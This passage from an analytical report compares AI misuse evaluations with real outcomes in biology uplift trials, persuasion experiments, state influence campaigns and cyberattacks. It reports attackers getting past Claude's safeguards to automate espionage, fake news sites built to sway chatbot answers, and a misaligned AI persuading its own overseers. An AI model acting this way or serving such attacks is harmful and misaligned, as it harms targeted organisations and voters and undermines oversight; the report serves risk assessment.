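To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI models increased the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site says the main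 result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair for the AI models it tested, although doubling the success rate at a real bottleneck would still matter.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got past each. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps in a task follow one another and the same people attempted all the tasks. If a few more people in one group make a good start, that group can stay ahead for the rest of the task. In a separate analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

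The model group fell behind only at the last step of cloning, which helps explain the main result. Growing cells was easier than expected. 55.3% of people with only the internet managed it, compared with 68.8% of those with models, who also did it about six days sooner. Only 12 people in the model group succeeded at cloning. So the models seem to have helped most with a task that many novices could learn without them, while the number who finished the whole workflow depended heavily on cloning, where models made no visible difference.

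A trial of this kind needs an end-to-end result to show whether people can finish, but it also needs a measure of every stage, because the end-to-end result alone would have shown almost nothing about where models helped. Active Site had registered one milestone for each task before the trial, but these came fairly late and missed a lot of early progress. The 22-step analysis was more informative, although it was exploratory. Future researchers could register the steps in advance to avoid suspicion that they picked the breakdown with the most interesting result. A bigger pilot would also give them a better idea of how many novices are likely to finish.

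Measuring each stage separately would still cover only the stages in the trial. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and tested each task on its own, so participants didn't have to use the product of one task in the next. They skipped several obstacles that a real attacker would face. They had only eight weeks, and no reason to persist as long as a determined attacker might.

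### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), a later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND, examined why so few people succeeded at cloning. The researchers read the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on the participants' choice, made at the computer, of which materials to use and how to combine them.

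The original trial recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones, which suggested that most failures happened later, at the bench. But many of the 56 had asked for several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. When the researchers counted what people had used in their last attempt, their estimate of where the failures happened changed.

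| Point reached | People | Share of those who reached the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Chose the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also had the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

The original count was 12 successes among 56 people, or 21%, which made the laboratory work look like the main barrier. The new count includes only the 29 people who could have succeeded, 12 of whom did. The models had often given wrong advice on a problem that requires no manual skill.

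The counts also allow a rough comparison of the two barriers. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices, and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. If instead everyone who made the right choices had succeeded at the bench, there would have been 29. On this calculation, bad decisions and laboratory failures held people back by similar amounts, and fixing either would have at least doubled the cloning success rate.

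The estimate of 25 is probably too high. People who made the right choices may have been more careful or more able than the others, so the others might have failed in the laboratory more often even with perfect advice. The researchers similarly say that nobody can know whether those who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway. But better models might also help with the laboratory work, or lead some of the 17 people who never requested materials to do so.

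SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that they handle badly written questions better. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is a reasonable prediction, but no novice in the trial used the newer models. Better answers might have led participants to ask different follow-up questions, which the old transcripts don't contain. SecureBio and RAND also chose this part of the task partly because they expected models to be capable of it, so it may not be typical of the rest of the workflow.

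The new counts also cover only people with access to models. Without the same counts for the internet group, we can't tell whether models caused mistakes or failed to correct mistakes people would have made anyway. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, but that finding used the older, more lenient way of counting.

The reanalysis shows test designers that even a stage-by-stage record can misidentify the bottleneck. The original trial measured participants' choice of materials, but it gave credit to people who asked for both right and wrong items. Only the notebooks showed which items they had used.

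### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people who doubt that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon point to tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't get from a chatbot's description of a technique. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that a lack of such knowledge, and of organisations able to share it, held back even state weapons programmes.

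In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio reply that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that dangerous work may not always require it, and that treating every skill as part of a single obstacle overstates how much protection inexperience provides.

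Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are common, citing the many students who learn them, including 7,500 who enter an international biology competition each year. But most students have teachers and work in established laboratories, so they are weaker evidence of what someone could learn alone and in secret. The Active Site trial is more useful because its participants had no instructors. More than half of those with only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge.

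The same trial also partly supports the sceptics. Of the 29 people in the model group who had the right materials and method for cloning, 17 still failed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it. Over the weeks, the people with models came to see them as less useful.

Some of this may be due to poor use of the models. The participants had four hours of training in using them, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, so they never asked a model to look at their work. Hong and colleagues suggest that more skilled users could have got more help. But they also found that people who used models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. More practice with chatbots might help, but the trial provides no clear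 evidence that it would.

Models still struggle with some of the judgement that experts acquire over years. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably would not know what to ask.

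This is one reason to think that novices may not be the people models help most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists also gained more than students, though not significantly. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of models on growing cells, but nearly all its participants had very little. A laboratory trial with more experienced people would be a better test, but it would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and research on new problems has no agreed measure of success.

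The dispute over tacit knowledge is much easier to test when it is about a particular actor and stage. Both sides can then predict how many such actors will succeed at that stage, with and without a model.

### Are laboratory trials too slow?

Experiments like Active Site's take too long for a developer that has a few weeks between training a model and releasing it. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the results didn't appear until February 2026. By the time SecureBio and RAND published their reanalysis, the models were well over a year old. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out during the trial, and participants could use it only in the trial's last two weeks.

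The trial took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out, according to a February post for METR (2026) by one of the people behind it. It cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Good benchmarks are expensive too. The writer estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for the collection that includes ProtocolQA, and a benchmark can become too easy for new models within months. The writer considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study, a bigger obstacle than money.

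It proposes running laboratory trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model in between. If novices' success rose in line with a benchmark over several trials, a good score on that benchmark would be more informative about the next model. If it did not, developers would know to stop relying on that benchmark. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once researchers have recruited participants. Researchers could also run a trial continuously, with new participants starting as new models come out.

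Some of what a trial measures also stays useful after the models it tested are obsolete. Before this trial, experts disagreed about how many novices would succeed without AI, and its results now provide a baseline. The METR post imagines a future trial in which models raise success by 15 percentage points. From a baseline of 6.6%, that would mean about 17 successes among 77 people, which a trial of the same size would probably detect. The detailed records can also be reused. SecureBio and RAND used the old notebooks and conversations to judge what newer models might change.

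These replies work best for models that a developer can restrict later. If a trial shows that the safeguards on an online model are too weak, the company can strengthen them, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. But a company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Six months could also be too long if a model suddenly became much more useful, as happened in AISI's cyber tests during 2026, because trials might confirm the change only after it had begun to matter.

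Quicker tests help with the schedule, but they don't involve a human participant. In the simulated laboratory project for GPT-6.2 that Turner describes, the model carried out the work itself. The result is relevant to automated laboratories, but much less relevant to whether a beginner would understand the model's advice and have the skill to follow it.

The METR post therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Some companies already act on other evidence. Anthropic says its assessments show that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons, though not novel ones, and says it is releasing the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. Reflection says it is in the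 early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

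## Does a persuasive model make an influence campaign work?

A novice who gets good laboratory advice from a model still has to do the work by hand. Someone using a model to run an influence campaign, an organised effort to sway public opinion or political decisions, has to get people to read the model's messages or talk with it. Most persuasion tests skip this stage by paying people to take part.

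### Testing persuasion as a skill

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then talk with a model instructed to change their view, or read something it wrote, and rate the statement again. Researchers compare their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. The difference, in percentage points, is the model's effect. Many small shifts and a few large ones can produce the same average, so an effect of ten points doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

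Cheaper methods give results that are harder to interpret. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI for assessing its o1 model mainly on how persuasive raters found its messages. Earlier research had found that such ratings rarely match a message's actual effect. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used another model to simulate a voter in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Nearly all the models tested persuaded it more than half the time, but people may respond differently.

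*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments with people. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political issues, for an average of nine minutes. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, and xAI's Grok 3 moved it by 9.1. An earlier version of GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's initial effect remained.

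Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made models more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added an estimated 1.6 points. For open-weight models, a method that selected the replies most likely to persuade added 2.3 points. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence also added 2.3 points, compared with telling it to be persuasive. Giving models personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, despite widespread worries about individually tailored propaganda.

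The selection method raised one small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, about the same as that of a much larger OpenAI model. An evaluator who tested only the original version would have underestimated how persuasive someone could make it.

The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors were probably a by-product of making more claims, since telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

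### Experts, petitions and time

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations, and the human persuaders could win cash prizes. The first three measured opinions:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
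| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposed policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking with a person.

Much of this lead came from how much information the models could provide. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters with extra coaching. A campaign that reaches people only through short posts would therefore benefit much less from this advantage.

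Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A small lasting change could matter if it reached enough people, but the effect measured right after a conversation is a poor guide to what remains by polling day.

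Campaigns also want to change what people do, as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after a conversation of about seven minutes. Persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. A fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign.

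The correlation between the two kinds of effect was close to zero, at 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. These figures come from only 15 and eight conditions respectively, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. An evaluator who measures only changes of opinion could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise people who already agree.

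Even a test of behaviour measures only what happens once someone is talking with the model. An influence campaign also needs accounts or outlets to publish through, some of an audience's attention, and enough time before a platform shuts it down.

### Reaching people and persuading them

The political scientist John Zaller argued that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues use this distinction and, unusually, measured both steps. In two experiments with 10,417 participants, they compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with videos, including real campaign advertisements. The models were about as persuasive as the videos. On one immigration question, a chatbot and a teacher's three-minute video each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and about five points remained around a month later.

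Chen and colleagues then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms to see whether people would talk with it. One advertisement offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, or about 0.9%. With a lasting effect of five points, the share of viewers persuaded would be

share who talk × effect on those who talk = 0.9% × 5% ≈ 0.04%

If 130 million American adults saw the advertisement, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. Doubling either the share of viewers who talk with the model or the share of those it persuades would double that number. But even a model that persuaded everyone it talked with would win over fewer than one in a hundred of the people who saw the advertisement, so on these figures the main limit is getting people to start a conversation.

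They also estimated what each persuaded voter would cost:

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

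Chatbots look cheaper here because Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would keep its whole experimental effect in the real world, while an advertisement would keep only 1%. The 1% was the lowest estimate for advertisements from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost of the YouTube method to about $7 per voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost between about $340 and $530 per voter.

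The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated how well chatbots would work outside a survey. They also found the cheapest method hard to expand, since Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes. Newer models may be more persuasive than the two they tested, but that would not make more people click on the advertisement.

### The Breakout Scale

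Investigators who discover a real campaign can rarely survey its audience before and after. They often use the Breakout Scale instead, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts campaigns into six categories by how far they spread:

1. one community on one platform;
2. one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform;
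3. several communities on several platforms;
4. coverage in mainstream media;
5. repetition by prominent people, such as celebrities or political candidates;
6. a policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence.

The categories depend on what outsiders can observe, so campaigns are easy to compare. But a story can appear in a newspaper without changing anyone's mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that a rigorous assessment of influence has to measure changes in behaviour against what would probably have happened without the campaign. By that standard, a high category is weak evidence that a campaign worked. At least for campaigns that depend on public posts, a low category is better evidence of failure, because posts can't persuade people who never see them.

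The ratings also depend on how much investigators know. OpenAI originally placed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category 3, partly because it seemed to have partnered with British websites. Later research indicated that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had added material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered its rating to Category 2 in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

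### What the campaigns used AI for

Stop News used ChatGPT to write articles and video scripts aimed at audiences in Africa and Britain. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos elsewhere or that the media had cited them.

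Other cases from 2026 fit this pattern. In August, OpenAI described an elaborate Russian campaign that was built around a website of copied academic work and appeared to have reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI had also found a Russian network called Rybar using ChatGPT to draft and translate posts. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports OpenAI's view that impact depended more on the reach and coordination of accounts than on AI-generated content alone.

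On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed two campaigns that had spread much further. OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 out of 6, and they were the first it had reported as high-impact, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

The Russian campaign ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and they seem to have written much of its published research themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. These denials show that officials thought the claims worth answering, but not that the public believed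 them.

One of the campaign's stories spread from Peru to Poland. The operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested denying entry to people who professed support for Bandera. Because a politician had responded publicly, OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

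AI seems to have contributed little to this success. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and generating fake material was a small part of the work. Some reports took credit for events the operators had not caused, so their own account of their influence is unreliable. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught. A model can therefore make one stage of a campaign easier while making detection more likely, at least when the company running the model monitors its use.

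AI was more useful to the Iranian campaign, which focused mainly on the war between the United States and Iran. Its operators invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish articles for small outlets, which published or republished nearly 100 of them. Linvill thinks that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have had much more trouble writing text this convincing. But some of the outlets were easy to publish in. One fake author posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without staff reviewing the post first.

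The campaign also posted AI-written comments on social media, which drew little apparent response. The operators had the same technology for both, but the articles appeared in places that already had readers. Articles and comments differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. It agrees with OpenAI's wider finding, reported by NPR, that campaigns placing stories in established outlets reached more people than those relying on fake accounts.

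None of the persuasion experiments measured whether an editor would accept an article. Editorial acceptance mattered to the Iranian campaign, and fluent writing helped with it, whereas writing was probably not the main constraint in phishing. Even so, nobody has shown how many readers the articles persuaded. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, similarly accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but notes that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

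### Could chatbots supply the audience?

These cases are a good reason not to treat a high persuasion score as a forecast of a successful campaign. Models were becoming more persuasive throughout this period, yet several campaigns that used them had tiny audiences. The two that spread furthest relied on the credibility of news outlets or unwitting researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more in influencing a large population.

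But the cases are weaker evidence about conversation, where models do best in experiments. The operators mostly used ChatGPT for articles, posts and paperwork, so their results are little evidence of what a campaign could achieve if many people talked with its model at length. OpenAI can also report only the campaigns it has detected, and others may have used different models or hidden more successfully.

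Hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Nobody has to pay them to start a conversation, so the low response to Chen and colleagues' advertisements may be a poor guide to this audience. An outside campaign would still have to influence what the chatbot tells them. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reports that researchers found fake local news sites across 14 American states that seemed designed to make chatbots favour certain candidates. The sites are evidence of an attempt, but to find out whether it worked, researchers would have to trace the sites' material into chatbots' answers and measure how those answers affected voters.

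A chatbot that repeats a planted claim is also using a much weaker form of persuasion than the models in the experiments, which were instructed to argue for one side throughout a conversation. But people may return to a chatbot many times. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it, and they call for experiments to find out.

Unlike an outside campaign, a company that runs a chatbot already has an audience and can decide which views its model will argue for. A persuasion score therefore measures one of the main things the company would still need for an influence campaign to work. Reach matters even less if the target is a single person. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI system could try to persuade the people responsible for checking it, who would have to read its output as part of their job.

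Investigators could easily overlook influence through private conversations, because it may never produce a viral post or a news story. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the Breakout Scale works well for campaigns that seek wide exposure but has limits for those that don't need it. The paper proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations with AI, integration into communities, and information in the models themselves. Anthropic had similarly called for new measures centred on building relationships in April 2025, after finding a commercial operation that used Claude to run fake social media personas for its clients.

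OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk is therefore easier to defend for covert campaigns that have to find their own audience. The evidence from those campaigns does not cover persuasion by a company with a popular chatbot, or by a model trying to influence its own overseers.

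## How well have evaluations matched real attacks?

The influence campaigns that OpenAI uncovered are one of the few cases where researchers can compare test results with real misuse. Cybersecurity has a longer record, because companies and governments routinely investigate and count attacks. But an attack that seems to confirm an earlier test score is weak evidence that the test predicts attacks, because people can easily find a test that matched the attack afterwards and forget the others.

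### What a fair comparison would need

A proper study needs four things: a test result, a forecast that somebody made from it in advance, an observed outcome, and a comparison between the two arrangements. Two similar groups could forecast the same events, one using domain scores and the other using results for the stages of a harm pathway. Researchers could then grade each forecast with the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy:

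(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that the group with domain scores gives a 60% chance that a certain kind of attack will double within a year, and the group with pathway results gives 20%. If attacks double, the groups score 0.16 and 0.64. If they don't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.04.

The groups would have to answer many questions. One result is weak evidence, since events correctly given a 20% chance still happen a fifth of the time. It would also help to have a third group that sees only past attack figures. "Attacks will increase" is a safe forecast in most years, and test results are useful only if they improve on it.

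None of the evaluations, trials or risk models discussed so far has all four parts. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts and compared them with an outcome, but that outcome was a laboratory trial rather than a real attack. Murray and colleagues call capability assessments "an imperfect proxy" for risk, and their cyber risk models turn benchmark scores into estimates of attacks and damage. In these models, the estimated uplift from AI is largest for three of the 14 attack tactics in ATT&CK: getting into a system, running malicious code there, and causing the final damage. This result is specific enough to check in principle, but checking it would require data on how often attackers succeed at each stage with and without AI, which incident reports rarely record.

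### Two forecasts from the NCSC

Intelligence analysts have come closer than evaluators to publishing forecasts that others can check. In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* estimated how much AI would help three kinds of attacker over the next two years. The numbers below represent its ratings: 0 for no uplift, 1 for minimal uplift, 2 for moderate uplift, 3 for "uplift" and 4 for significant uplift.

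| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers and hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | 3 | 3 | 4, from a low base |
| Making malware and exploits | Possible uplift | 1 | 2, from a low base |
| Moving through the network | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Removing data | 3 | 3 | 3 |

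The table is arranged by actor and stage, like a pathway analysis, but the analysts based it on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and published research. It is therefore evidence about threat analysis in general, and only indirect evidence about tests of models.

Most of its cells are hard to score, because incident records don't show what attackers could have done without AI. The NCSC did say that more numerous, more complex and more damaging attacks would be signs that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. But all three changes could also happen for other reasons, such as a war or ransomware becoming more popular.

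The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) has forecasts that are easier to check. The NCSC was almost certain that most groups outside the most capable states would use or adapt commercial and open models, and that AI tools would increase the volume of attacks on known flaws. It thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" because skilled people would still need to be involved.

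### The espionage campaign of 2025

Six months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation the company had detected and stopped. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into doing 80–90% of the work of the intrusions, from reconnaissance to gathering data to steal. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence".

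Skill tests of the time had suggested that models could do many of the separate tasks in such an operation, while tests of whole attacks had suggested that a model couldn't finish one alone. Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro, published that month, showed both patterns. The campaign fits both findings, since people still did some of the work. But neither kind of test included a person working with the model, as the attackers did with Claude, so a score of zero on multi-stage attacks was a poor guide to how useful a model could be in one.

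Neither kind of score indicated who would attack. The NCSC did better, judging in 2024 that highly capable states were best placed to use AI in advanced operations. The motive was also an old one, which is consistent with the NCSC's judgement in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

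The campaign's outcome depended on safeguards and monitoring as well as on the model's capability. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards, and the campaign ended because Anthropic was monitoring its own service. Testing a model with its safeguards off doesn't show whether attackers could get past them or whether monitoring would stop an attack.

One forecast in the NCSC's table fits the campaign less well: it expected AI to give highly capable states minimal help in moving through a network, but the attackers seem to have automated most of the intrusion. The forecast may still be right, because a model can do much of the work without providing much uplift. A state-sponsored group presumably has staff who can do the same work, and nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations it would have attacked without Claude.

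The NCSC's forecast about full automation has become hard to judge for another reason. In the summer of 2026, models broke into real systems during security tests, with no human attacker directing them. Most used basic methods, but the forecast was about "advanced" attacks. Without an agreed definition of "advanced", fair-minded people could disagree about whether the forecast was right.

### The rise in autumn 2026

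In the year to the end of August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). For large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: an attacker exploited a public-facing application, sent phishing messages, misused a valid account or exploited a remote service.

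The change came just after that period. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. Attackers across several sectors were combining software designed for red-team exercises with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found the weaknesses were old and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

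Other countries have reported similar changes. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this suspicion is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's record of what its own model did. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). The warning supports the NCSC's timing, though the attacks may not all have succeeded.

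The two forecasts that the NCSC was almost certain about in May 2025 look right so far. Attackers turned to commercial and open models, and they went after known weaknesses. These were fairly safe predictions, and forecasters might have made them without seeing any test results.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of AISI's simulated network attacks. AISI has put open-weight models four to six months behind the leading models, which suggests that open models would reach similar abilities between August and October. The rise in attacks began in September. This calculation was made after the event, so it doesn't count as a forecast, and the match could also be a coincidence. Some attackers were using resold access to closed models. Others may have needed far less ability than AISI's simulated attack requires, since they were looking for forgotten keys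 and missing updates.

Skill scores and pathway tests both focused on how difficult an attack a model could manage. In the autumn, easy attacks seem to have become cheaper to try many times. The risk models from Murray and colleagues never made the number of attempts the main source of extra risk, because the simulated experts expected extra attempts to get attackers caught. The simulated experts were right that such attacks are easy to notice, but attackers seem to have gone ahead anyway. The NCSC hasn't separated new attackers from existing ones who attack more often, so the models may still turn out to be right about which factor grew most.

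### More flaws, a similar share exploited

Figures on software flaws seem less alarming. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) adds that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, and that the share exploited by attackers has stayed near 1.4%.

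A steady share of a much larger total is still an increase. If attackers exploited 1.4% of flaws in both years, the number exploited would have risen from under 700 to about 1,400. Google's figures also show growth. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives the numbers:

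| Monthly average | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited | 10.5 | 18 | +71% |
| Flaws exploited before a fix existed | 8 | 11 | +38% |

VulnCheck, however, found nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 80 a month, more than four times Google's figure. The two firms must be counting different things, so neither number reliably measures total exploitation, though each firm's numbers may still fairly show the trend in what it counts.

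*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) also reports other VulnCheck results, which are mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but the median would also fall if the surge in published flaws simply meant that more of the available flaws were new. The number exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200, although far more flaws were being published. Given the delay between publication and exploitation, the 1.4% figure will probably rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded this autumn.

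AI has helped people find software flaws, as the skill tests suggested it would. VulnCheck linked 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses the company's models to look for flaws, had reported more than 23,000 findings. Of these, 126 had led to published records, and attackers had exploited one of those. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck concludes that, for now, frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

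That reading is reasonable, but it depends on a one-sided sample, because researchers who use AI to find a flaw often announce it, while attackers have good reason to keep it secret. The number of flaws exploited before a fix existed is a better measure of what attackers discover on their own, and on Google's figures it rose only modestly.

A score for finding flaws could not have shown whether attackers or defenders would benefit, because both use the same skill. In its primer, CSIS asks evaluators to consider defenders separately, and these figures support doing so. Security teams face a similar problem when they decide which flaws to fix first. Abdullahi advises them to look at actual exploitation, exposed systems and the effect on the business, because a severity score alone is not enough.

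The flaw statistics are also compatible with the NCSC's warning. One flaw can be used against thousands of organisations, and an attacker with a stolen password doesn't need a flaw. Attacks could therefore multiply while the number of exploited flaws barely changed.

### What the incident record misses

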